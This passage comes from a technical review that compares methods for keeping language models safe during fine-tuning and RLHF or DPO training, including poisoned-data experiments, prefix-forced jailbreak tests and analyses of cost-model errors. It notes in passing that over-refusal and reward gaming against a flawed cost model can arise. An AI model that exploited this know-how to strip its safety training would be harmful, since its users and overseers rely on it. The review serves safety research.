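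On Qwen-3.5-9B, a developer might well prefer Booster to the limit. Booster's accuracy was 59.7%, against 32.5% for the model trained under the limit, but its harmful score was seven points higher. Plain fine-tuning was less accurate and less safe than either. Booster had 20 passes of safety training and the model under the limit had three, so part of Booster's lead may come from its starting point.

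All of these accuracy figures need caution. In this study, Llama-3.1-8B solves 18.5% of the maths problems before any training, but *Learning to Stay Safe* reports 79.4% for the same model on the same benchmark. One likely reason is that this study's test cuts answers off after 256 tokens and requires an exact match with the extracted result. Much of the apparent learning, and much of the apparent loss of accuracy from keeping the model safe, may therefore reflect changes in its ability to give short answers in the expected format more than changes in its skill at maths.

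The limit reduced accuracy much less on the two classification tasks. With Qwen-3.5-4B on film reviews, it lowered the harmful score from 54.6% to 34.0% and accuracy from 97.3% to 95.7%. On news stories, the harmful score fell from 54.5% to 34.0% while accuracy rose from 89.0% to 92.7%. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right label anywhere, so a wordy model can pass by naming several topics. This may be how the original Qwen-3.5-4B got a perfect score on news.

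### Less poison and looser limits

Half-poisoned data is an extreme case. Entesari and Fazlyab also varied the poison ratio on Qwen-3.5-4B. The table shows harmful scores and maths accuracy.

| Poison ratio | Plain fine-tuning | SafeGrad | Limit on degradation | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.0% / 66.5% | 41.5% / 62.3% | 38.6% / 39.5% | 36.7% / 15.3% |
| 0.1 | 51.0% / 66.5% | 41.8% / 60.0% | 38.9% / 38.2% | 36.6% / 13.3% |
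| 0.25 | 60.5% / 66.0% | 46.1% / 58.8% | 40.4% / 38.0% | 36.9% / 13.7% |

The limit's advantage over AsFT is much more reliable here, at about 24 points of accuracy with little variation between seeds. However, SafeGrad looks attractive at low poison ratios, since at 0.05 it was nearly 23 points more accurate than the limit, with a harmful score less than three points higher.

Under the limit, the harmful score barely changes with the poison ratio. On the review task, it rises from 31.1% to 34.0% as the ratio increases from 0.05 to 0.5, compared with a rise from 42.5% to 54.6% under plain fine-tuning. A limit should keep the score steady, since the allowance doesn't depend on the task data. But AsFT and SafeLoRA are just as steady on this task, and AsFT uses a fixed penalty, so this steadiness doesn't require a limit.

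Entesari and Fazlyab varied the threshold $\tau$ from 0 to 0.2 on film reviews, and the results raise doubts about how well the limit can be adjusted. The harmful score stayed between 31.1% and 35.0% and accuracy between 92.0% and 93.5%, which they describe as robustness. Yet these thresholds differ greatly in strictness. At $\tau = 0$, the ramp equals 1 for an unchanged example, so the aligned model itself exceeds the limit by a factor of 20. At $\tau = 0.2$, every example may degrade by 0.1 without any correction. Loosening the threshold would have improved accuracy by at most a point or so on this task, and the sweep didn't include maths, where there was more to gain.

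The results show that a strict limit on degradation can keep harm at the aligned model's level. They don't show that it does so better than a limit on the plain average, because the paper doesn't test one. The tables report harm on new prompts but not the share of safety examples that exceeded the threshold, so they don't establish whether the final models met the limit.

### The limit is only as good as its starting point

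The method measures degradation from the aligned model, so it doesn't show whether that model was already unsafe. The safety training raised the harmful score of two of the three models, from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama. Llama would still be unsafe if fine-tuning kept it at that level. Fang and colleagues also found that BeaverTails made models less safe. Its "safe" examples are answers that people judged harmless, not necessarily refusals, so training on them may teach a model to answer more often.

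Entesari and Fazlyab tried a better starting point, the models from the first stage of Antibody, and applied their own limit during fine-tuning. Antibody strengthens a model against harmful fine-tuning in both stages of training.

| Model | Harmful score at the start | After reviews | After news | After maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 20.4% | 37.8% | 35.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 22.4% | 44.4% | 36.4% | 34.1% |
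| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.6% | 63.5% | 64.1% | 54.3% |

The harmful score rose by 12 to 22 points in every case, although the limit was meant to keep the models as safe as they were at the start. Antibody's own second stage led to less harm than the limit did on reviews and news, but more on maths. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest that the loss on BeaverTails doesn't capture all of the extra safety, and they did not retune the settings for the new starting point.

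Another explanation is that the method often acts like ordinary safety training. With a learning rate of 0.00001, $\kappa$ is 100,000, so a small breach in one batch produces a correction that is probably much larger than the task gradient. After AdamW rescales it, the step may be nearly the same as a training step on the BeaverTails examples, which would pull any model towards the behaviour those examples teach. Consistent with this, the final harmful scores on Qwen-3.5-4B are close to the 34% to 36% that the method reached from the standard starting point.

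The safer start still helped the two larger models. On maths, Llama ended with a harmful score of 54.3% and an accuracy of 30.0%, compared with 79.4% and 26.8% from the standard start. Qwen-3.5-9B ended with a harmful score of 34.1%, compared with 54.8% from the standard start, and its accuracy was also slightly higher.

### The same limit with the Lagrangian method

The correction needs a separate gradient for the safety limit, so each step takes about twice as long as in plain fine-tuning. SafeGrad and AsFT were even slower in the same timing test. To save time, Entesari and Fazlyab also enforced their limit with the Lagrangian method, which needs only one combined gradient per step, so each step takes about as long as with an ordinary penalty.

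| Task | Correction of each step | Lagrangian method |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 31.7% / 94.0% | 31.1% / 94.0% |
| News stories | 32.4% / 93.0% | 34.6% / 93.5% |
| Maths | 30.3% / 14.0% | 38.0% / 15.5% |

Accuracy differed by at most 1.5 points. The correction produced less harm than the Lagrangian method on news and maths, which Entesari and Fazlyab attribute to its ability to keep the model within the limit throughout training. But the correction's maths figure of 30.3% comes from the unusually cautious run mentioned above. Its average over three seeds was 36.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so the true difference on maths could be close to zero.

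This comparison is valuable because it changes only how training enforces the restriction, which few experiments do. The enforcement method made little clear difference here, whereas changing the starting model changed Llama's harmful score on maths by 25 points. The test is incomplete because it did not include a fixed penalty on the same ramp.

### Restricting weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, combine a projection of the weight updates with a restriction on the activations. For the projection, they record the inputs that a layer receives while the aligned model refuses harmful prompts, then remove the part of each update that would change the layer's output on those inputs.

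Suppose a layer has two inputs and harmful prompts always produce the values $(1, 0)$. An update of $(5, 3)$ to the weights for one output would change that output by 5 on those prompts. Projection reduces the update to $(0, 3)$, which has no effect on them. The output still changes by 3 on a task prompt with inputs $(1, 1)$, so the layer can learn. Real inputs vary in thousands of directions, and the method permits updates only in directions where the inputs from harmful prompts barely vary.

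This protection depends on the inputs staying the same. If fine-tuning changes earlier layers so that a harmful prompt now produces $(1, 0.5)$, the update $(0, 3)$ shifts the output by 1.5. The second part of the method is meant to prevent that with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Peng and colleagues pick the 100 features most closely tied to refusals and penalise any change in them on harmful prompts. They describe both parts as constraints, but the second is a fixed penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$.

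They also argue mathematically that neither part is enough alone. They split the change in a layer's output into one term for changed weights and one for changed inputs, and note that both must be small for their sum to have a small bound. The two terms aren't independent, because for a given prompt, a layer's inputs change only if earlier weights do. A strict enough limit on every weight would therefore control both. The argument still matters because the method projects only one weight matrix per layer, and only in the middle layers.

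The table below shows harmful scores and accuracy, averaged over reviews, news and maths, after full fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. Some of the paper's printed averages don't match its results for individual tasks, so the averages here are recalculated from those results.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% / 82.8% | 14.5% / 80.1% | 19.6% / 82.9% | 12.8% / 84.4% |
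| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% / 84.4% | 17.1% / 81.0% | 19.7% / 80.5% | 10.9% / 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% / 83.9% | 19.2% / 82.2% | 31.9% / 82.1% | 23.8% / 86.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% / 85.0% | 17.0% / 82.8% | 20.0% / 82.5% | 10.1% / 87.7% |

Either the weight projection or the activation penalty alone achieves most of the reduction in harm, and on Mistral the projection alone was safer than the combination. On three of the four models, each restriction lowers accuracy when used alone, yet on all four the combination is more accurate than plain fine-tuning. This is harder to explain, because a second restriction can only narrow the choice of models further. It might still improve accuracy on new questions by preventing overfitting, but a gain on every model would be surprising.

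The paper's main results come from another set of runs, and the two sets give different results for the same methods. AsFT's maths accuracy on Llama-3 is 40.4% in one and 60.2% in the other. In the main results, Llama-2 reaches 70.8% on maths with plain fine-tuning, while Alssum and colleagues measured 24.8% for a model of the same family and size with LoRA. Until someone reproduces these experiments, the claim that the combination does not reduce accuracy is weak.

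Harmful data still makes the model less safe under the two restrictions. On film reviews with Llama-2, the harmful score rose from 10.5% at a poison ratio of 0.05 to 30.8% at 0.5. Plain fine-tuning was far worse, at 72.7% and 82.0%. In a separate test, a higher learning rate raised the combined method's harmful score from 35% to 68%. An exact projection would have blocked the damage at any step size, so the updates must still include some movement in the directions that affect refusals.

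Training takes less than 10% longer. Before the first run, a developer must train the autoencoder, which takes about 6.5 hours, and compute the projection, which takes 18 minutes, but can reuse both for later runs on the same model.

### Protecting general skills while adding safety

Projection can also protect capability from safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment). The method could suit a developer who has already fine-tuned a model and wants to repair its refusals.

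OGPSA computes a reference gradient of the loss on each of a few small datasets, each representing a general ability such as reasoning, coding or truthfulness. It then removes the part of every safety gradient that lies in the span of these reference gradients. If the reference gradients are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$, they span the first two coordinates, so a safety gradient of $(2, -1, 4)$ becomes $(0, 0, 4)$. The reference gradients change with the weights, so the method recomputes them at regular intervals.

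A-GEM removes only the part of a safety update that conflicts with the reference gradient, while OGPSA also removes any part that agrees with it. In the example, the original safety step would have lowered the first reference loss, and the projection discards that improvement. Sun and colleagues accept this in return for a simple rule that keeps the selected losses unchanged to a first approximation. They don't claim that it preserves abilities in general. The rule doesn't directly protect abilities outside the reference datasets, and even protected abilities can decline over many steps.

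The experiments used OGPSA with ordinary training on safe answers followed by DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. OGPSA raised the average gain over the original model from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because this average combines safety tests with tests of truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, a large gain in safety could offset a loss of capability. The average alone is therefore a poor measure of capability loss.

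### Limiting the loss of capability instead

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also act on safety after the damage, but they state an explicit limit on the capability cost. Starting from the fine-tuned model, they solve

$$\max_\theta \; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{task}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) + 0.1,$$

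where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the loss on harmful text. Raising this loss makes such text less probable. The safety term is now the objective and the task loss carries the limit, which suits a developer who can't accept more than a small drop in performance.

The method estimates how sharply the task loss curves in each direction and takes smaller steps where the curvature is high. If the gradient of the harmful loss is $(1, 1)$ and the task loss has a curvature of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the step is proportional to $(0.01, 1)$, so most of the movement is in the direction that disturbs the task least. The calculation uses 50 harmful examples to set the direction and several hundred others to estimate the curvature.

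Bach and colleagues base this approach on evidence that fine-tuning displaces safety without erasing it. The losses on different harmful examples kept almost the same ranking after fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.99. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model retains much of its ability to refuse. However, the correlation would also be perfect if every harmful answer became more probable by the same factor, which would make the model less safe.

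After LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, the method restored most of the lost safety. The table compares it with plain fine-tuning and SaLoRA, giving the share of harmful responses followed by the test loss on Dolly.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | SaLoRA | Curvature-aware restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% / 1.2 | 8.1% / 1.2 | 3.0% / 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7% / 1.2 | 3.4% / 1.2 | 1.5% / 1.4 |
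| Llama-2-7B | 21.4% / 1.1 | 0.0% / 1.1 | 0.0% / 1.3 |

The test loss rose by 0.2 on two of the three models, twice the stated allowance. The limit applies to a different set of task examples, which may explain part of the excess. But the method also doesn't enforce the limit directly, because Bach and colleagues drop the explicit restriction to keep the calculation manageable and rely on small steps and numerical safeguards instead. If the loss is an average over tokens, as its size suggests, a rise of 0.2 means that the typical probability of a correct token fell by about 18%.

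On Llama-2, SaLoRA matched restoration's harmful response rate without raising task loss, so restoration was the worse choice on these two measures. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests with poisoned data, SaLoRA had almost no effect, even at a poison ratio of 0.05. SaLoRA may have worked on Dolly because the data was harmless, or the two groups may have implemented it differently.

General skills mostly held up or recovered after restoration. Maths accuracy rose from 72.4% after fine-tuning to 76.5% after restoration for Llama-3.1, and from 60.2% to 75.1% for Qwen. The original models scored 75.2% and 76.4%. Restoration seems to move the model partway back to its original state, which would explain both the recovered skills and the higher loss on Dolly.

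Bach and colleagues varied the allowance on Llama-3.1. Harmful responses fell from 5.5% at an allowance of 0.1 to 3.0% at 0.2 and 2.0% at 0.4, and scores on two tests of general knowledge changed little. The sweep doesn't include the Dolly loss, which the allowance is supposed to control.

Raising the loss on harmful text is not enough, because a model can become very unlikely to produce one harmful wording and still produce others, or produce nonsense. On Llama-3.1, simple gradient ascent raised this loss from 8.8 to 25.9, but 24.5% of responses were still harmful, and accuracy on a science exam fell from 51.8% to 30.5%. The curvature-aware method raised the loss only to 15.5, yet just 3.0% of responses were harmful, as the table shows.

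The restored safety is also shallower than the original. When the researchers forced Llama-3.1 to begin its answers with four words of compliance, the restored model gave harmful responses to 63.0% of prompts, compared with 78.4% for the model after plain fine-tuning and 47.4% for the original. After full fine-tuning, which had done more damage than LoRA, restoration reduced harmful responses from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama-2. In a timing test on Llama-2, the procedure took 18.5 minutes, compared with 14.3 for plain LoRA training, and raised the memory required from 22 to 49 gigabytes.

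## Training on preferences under a safety limit

Developers face the same choice between a limit and a fixed weight when a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred one usually scores higher. Under the usual formula, an answer with a score of 2 has a 73% chance of being preferred to one with a score of 1. The language model then generates its own answers, and training raises their average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was at the start of this stage.

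Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. In the ideal RLHF solution, the reward for an answer $y$ equals $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ plus a constant for the prompt, where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to $y$. DPO puts this expression in place of the reward and trains on the pairs directly. With $y_w$ as the preferred answer and $y_l$ as the other, the loss is

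$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

### Safe RLHF

A detailed answer about how to commit a crime is more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful, so a single reward has to mix the two. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harm and label each one safe or unsafe. A reward model $r$ learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $c$ learns from the harm rankings and the labels, so that a positive cost means a harmful answer. The training problem is then

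$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le b,$$

where the model itself generates the answers $y$.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit so that every possible answer had to meet it, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter version. They set $b$ to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Like a limit on the average safety loss, the limit on the average score allows some harmful answers if the others score low enough.

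Safe RLHF enforces the limit with the Lagrangian method, using a moving average of the cost. It updates the logarithm of λ, so λ can become small but never reaches zero. Dai and colleagues describe their work as the first to combine RLHF with this kind of safe reinforcement learning, although *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the safety dataset, had trained Alpaca-7B with an adaptive λ a few months earlier.

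After three rounds, Alpaca-7B's share of harmful answers had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings also rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. Each round added newly labelled data, and the later ones included prompts from people who deliberately attacked the model, so the adaptive λ can't explain all of the improvement.

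In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with training on the reward $r - \nu c$, where the weight $\nu$ was fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' answers with those of Alpaca-7B. Training with the two lowest weights favoured helpfulness over safety, and training with the three highest did the reverse. Even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller combined improvements in helpfulness and safety than Safe RLHF.

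This is evidence that λ is hard to choose in advance, but not that fixed weights are inherently worse. The RLHF objective is concave in the model's output probabilities, so in theory some fixed weight reproduces each constrained solution. The best weight may lie between the values tested. The two methods may also have had KL penalties of different strength. Safe RLHF divides the weighted reward by $1+\lambda$, but the formula for the fixed-weight runs has no such division. If the code followed the formulas, a run with $\nu = 100$ had a KL penalty about 50 times weaker, relative to the reward, than a Lagrangian run at $\lambda = 100$, so it could drift much further from the reference model.

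Later researchers have mostly criticised Safe RLHF for needing too much compute, being unstable and limiting only the average cost. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, report that a method based on DPO achieves higher rewards than Safe RLHF under the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and extends the method to guarantee this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which restricts the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

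### A fixed penalty that acts only on violations

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make the opposite case. They keep the limit but give up the adaptive λ, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - b)$$

with a fixed λ, plus the usual KL penalty. They call this a rectified penalty. Unlike a weighted sum, it has no effect while the model is within the limit. It also differs from the squared penalty on violations described earlier, which fades away near the limit and so lets training stop slightly beyond it. The rectified penalty keeps its full slope right up to the limit.

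The earlier one-weight example shows the difference. The task loss is $(\theta - a)^2$, the safety loss is $\theta^2$ and the limit is 0.04. The table gives the final safety loss for three task optima $a$.

| Method | $a = 0.1$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 10 | 0.0001 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| Rectified penalty, λ = 10 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
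| Rectified penalty, λ = 2 | 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.444 |

With λ = 10, the rectified penalty gives the constrained solution on all three tasks, because λ is larger than the multipliers the Lagrangian method would find (0, 4 and 9). With λ = 2, the penalty is too weak for the second and third tasks. This is the classical exact-penalty condition for convex problems, under which the rectified penalty recovers the constrained solution whenever λ exceeds the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. A developer therefore needs only an upper bound on $\lambda^*$, but would need its exact value to use a weighted sum.

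A known safe model gives such a bound. Suppose its expected cost is 4 below the limit and its objective is 2 below the best the limit allows. If another model exceeds the limit by 1, mixing one part of the safe model with four parts of the violating one meets the limit exactly. The mixture can't beat the constrained optimum, so the violating model's objective can exceed that optimum by at most $2/4 = 0.5$. Any λ above 0.5 cancels this advantage. The argument assumes that the model can represent such mixtures and that training finds the true optimum.

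Pandit and colleagues prove a weaker result. By their theorem, if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, setting $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the expected cost within $\varepsilon$ of the limit, with a reward at least as high as the constrained solution's. The reward can be higher because the model may exceed the limit.

The proof also assumes that the constrained solution has a non-negative reward, a condition missing from the theorem. Suppose $R_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10$, and there are only two possible answers. The safe answer has a reward of −1 and is exactly at the limit, while the other has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15. Their penalised objectives are −1 and −0.5, so training picks the unsafe answer, whose violation is larger than $\varepsilon$. Requiring $\lambda \ge 2R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ fixes the theorem. Even then, it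 guarantees only a low average score from the cost model, so "certifiable" doesn't mean that every answer is safe.

### Results with the rectified penalty

Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty. Their cost model learns only from safe or unsafe labels, not from rankings. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained a model with each combination of cost model and penalty, then had people judge each model's answers to prompts from the team's own evaluation set.

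| Cost model | Enforcement | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian method | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Lagrangian method | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6.3 points with the old cost model and by 18.3 points with the new one, without making the model less helpful. This is some of the most direct evidence for a fixed penalty. But Pandit and colleagues chose λ by trying several values, and the result depends on how well they tuned the Lagrangian method.

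In a larger test with 1,172 prompts, people compared the full method with Safe RLHF. The full method won 677 comparisons on harmlessness, lost 455 and tied 40. On helpfulness it won 602, lost 503 and tied 67. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate was 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.2% for helpfulness, so the abstract's figure of about 60% for both is too high for helpfulness in this comparison. Against SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness first and safety afterwards, the win rate was 51.9% for harmlessness and 60.0% for helpfulness.

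The results still depended on the penalty strength λ. With λ between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, remained unsafe. With λ = 30, every answer fell in the safe region, but helpfulness dropped considerably. Raising λ beyond $\lambda^*$ should in theory make no further difference, but each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the average cost. A model close to the limit will therefore often appear to violate it, and a large λ then produces a large correction. The rectified penalty reduces the need to tune λ but doesn't remove it.

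### When the cost model is wrong

Dai and colleagues report that the cost models from their second and third rounds classified about 85% of test answers correctly. Suppose a cost model correctly classifies 85% of harmful answers and 85% of harmless ones, and 5% of the language model's answers are harmful. The cost model then flags about 18.5% of all answers, and more than three quarters of those are harmless. As the language model becomes safer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged answers, which could encourage over-refusal.

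Pandit and colleagues found much larger errors when they tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Their own cost model, trained on the same data for this comparison, flagged 22 of the safe answers and missed eight unsafe ones. A different cut-off or model version may explain the conflict with Dai and colleagues' figure.

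When annotators compare two safe answers, the ranking loss raises the cost of the less safe one. Pandit and colleagues argue that this can push the cost above zero, and they attribute the excess of false alarms, in which safe answers are classed as unsafe, to this effect. In their example, a very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and a group of five answers is enough to give another safe answer a cost of about 0.1. But they count each label once per answer, while Dai and colleagues' loss counts the labels again in every pair. With one ranking term and one label term per comparison, the second answer's cost settles at half the first's, or −0.45, which is still safe. The example therefore doesn't explain the excess of false alarms, though the excess may be real.

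The two groups also disagree about whether to use rankings at all. Dai and colleagues found that using a plain safety classifier as the source of costs improved harmlessness much less than using their combined cost model. Pandit and colleagues found that a classifier worked better. Pandit's group used new training data concentrated on jailbreaks and on harmless answers that contain alarming words, so the data may matter more than the loss.

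A method can also look good because it is scored with the cost model used to train it. Pandit and colleagues report that their model gave safe answers to 106 of 120 new jailbreak prompts, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but they scored the answers with the cost model used to train their model. Their human comparisons are more reliable and show a smaller advantage.

### Primal-dual training with DPO

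Safe RLHF needs a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. DPO could save memory, but it would need preferences about the combined score $r - \lambda c$, and the data contain only separate preferences about helpfulness and harm. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* first trains one model on the helpfulness preferences with ordinary DPO, then uses that model's probabilities in place of the reward.

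For a harmful answer $y_h$ and a safer answer $y_s$, define a model's preference for the harmful one as

$$m(\pi) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s)}.$$

The second stage trains a new model on the harm preferences with the loss $-\log\sigma\big((m(\pi_{\text{help}}) - m(\pi))/\lambda\big)$, where $\pi_{\text{help}}$ is the model from the first stage. At the optimum, $m(\pi)$ equals $m(\pi_{\text{help}})$ minus $\lambda$ times the difference in cost. For example, if $m(\pi_{\text{help}})$ is 0.5 in favour of the harmful answer, the costs differ by 1 and $\lambda$ is 2, then $m(\pi)$ is 1.5 against it.

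The full algorithm repeats the second stage $K$ times, updating λ after each. The paper proves that the shortfall in the objective and the violation of the limit both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from errors due to limited data. It assumes that some model is strictly within the limit and that the developer knows an upper bound on the multiplier, like the one the rectified penalty needs.

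The guarantee has little practical use at the scale of language models. The data error grows with the square root of the number of possible prompts and answers, which is enormous. Making the main error ten times smaller also takes 100 times as many rounds, and each round trains a language model.

The experiments used a simpler procedure. The main version is a fixed-penalty method, with λ set to 1, 2, 3 or 4. A second version adapts λ, starting from the model trained at λ = 2. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both versions combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than earlier methods. On the Safe RLHF test data, both did worse than the final Safe RLHF model. Adapting λ took less than an hour and improved the results considerably, but it used a cost model from the Safe RLHF project, and closely related models scored the answers.

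### The average model and the model that is released

The $1/\sqrt{K}$ guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all $K$ rounds, whereas developers normally release the last one. Suppose the limit is 0 and training alternates between a model with an expected cost of 2 and one with an expected cost of −2. Their average cost meets the limit exactly, but a developer who stops training at the first model releases one that violates it. Drawing one of the two at random for each request would meet the limit on average, but half of the answers would come from the unsafe model. Averaging the two models' weights wouldn't solve the problem either, because the resulting network doesn't generally give the average of their answers.

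A guarantee for the final model is called last-iterate convergence. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple game. One player changes $x$ to raise $xy$, and the other changes $y$ to lower it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates make the players circle the solution while their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step. If they start at a distance of 1, they are 1.64 away after 100 steps, although the average of their positions is only 0.26 away.

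To fix this, they predict the next step for both the model and λ, then compute the real update from that prediction. In the same game, this reduces the distance by about 0.5% per step, to roughly 0.60 after 100 steps. The damping described earlier follows a similar principle but changes only the update of λ.

Li and colleagues prove that this optimistic method converges to the constrained optimum if it can set the probability of every answer freely. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some model is strictly within the limit, and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above some positive minimum. For a real network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, so the released model may still violate the limit. The size of that neighbourhood depends on estimation errors and on how well the network can represent the ideal answers.

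Cycling is also less of a danger in RLHF than in this game. The game has no curvature, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF adds some, and the plain Lagrangian updates settled at the solution in the earlier example, where $(\theta-1)^2$ provided curvature. A developer who worries about cycling can save models during training, measure each one's harm on new prompts and release one that meets the limit. This works with any method, though it takes extra testing.

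### SafeDPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires that the model never give a harmful answer, a requirement that Dai and colleagues had relaxed. The ideal solution removes all harmful answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the reference model gives a helpful answer with probability 0.3, a refusal with probability 0.2 and a harmful answer with probability 0.5, and the rewards are equal, the new probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the helpful answer and the refusal each have a cost of −1 and the harmful answer has a cost of 1, the reference model's average cost is 0, so an average limit of 0 would allow it to stay as it is.

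SafeDPO gets this result by editing the preference data. If annotators preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, it swaps the two. If both answers are harmful, it drops the pair. It leaves all other pairs unchanged. Ordinary DPO can then train on the edited pairs without a reward model, cost model or λ. Kim and colleagues prove that this method has the same ideal solution as training under the strict requirement, provided the reference model gives safe answers at least some minimum total probability on every prompt.

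The method also has a safety margin Δ, which strengthens training on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer. Once the safe answer leads by 2 on the scale inside $\sigma$, ordinary DPO trains on the pair at only 12% of full strength. With Δ = 4, training continues at 88%. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the ideal solution. *BSO* (2026) objects that the margin is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the objective. Both claims are right. The ideal solution needs an infinite lead, which no actual run reaches, and the theory doesn't determine how fast training should approach it.

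The proof also assumes ideal training on unlimited data. The experiments used about 27,000 pairs, and a harmful answer unlike any in those pairs may keep much of its probability. Kim and colleagues report that SafeDPO made models of up to 13 billion parameters substantially safer while keeping helpfulness competitive. In the primal-dual DPO experiments, SafeDPO had a clearly worse trade-off between safety and helpfulness than primal-dual DPO, but it is much simpler and trains only one model.

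### What carries over to supervised fine-tuning

The enforcement methods also apply directly to fine-tuning on example answers. A developer could minimise $L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\max(0, L_{\text{safe}} - \varepsilon)$, and λ would again only have to be large enough. Optimistic updates could work too, because they need only gradients and a measured violation.

The two kinds of training differ mainly in how they measure safety. In supervised fine-tuning, the safety loss measures the probability of particular refusals, and a model can have a low loss and still answer harmfully. Safe RLHF scores the answers that the model actually gives, which is closer to what the developer wants to limit. But it has to generate new answers throughout training, and it depends on the accuracy of the cost model. If the cost model fails to detect a kind of harmful answer, training can favour such answers because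 they earn a high reward without a penalty. The DPO methods fall in between, since they learn from the model's probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

The helpfulness results carry over less well. Dai and colleagues started from a model that gave harmful answers to more than half of their test prompts, so they measured how well training adds safety, not how well it preserves safety while the model learns a new task. Their helpfulness gains are also relative to that weak model. The capability lost to the safety limit would be the difference from a model trained on helpfulness preferences alone, but this would be measured by people's or a judge's preferences, which may not correspond to accuracy on a task such as maths or coding.

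## How much of the cost comes from the training setup

Most of the experiments so far compared a safety method with plain fine-tuning, so poor settings in the plain run make every method look better. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that this has skewed the comparisons. They claim that when fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety, the cause is often poor training settings rather than an inherent trade-off.

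### What better settings achieve

The learning rate scales each update to the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples that contribute to an update. Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of several batches before making one update, which has much the same effect as a larger batch.

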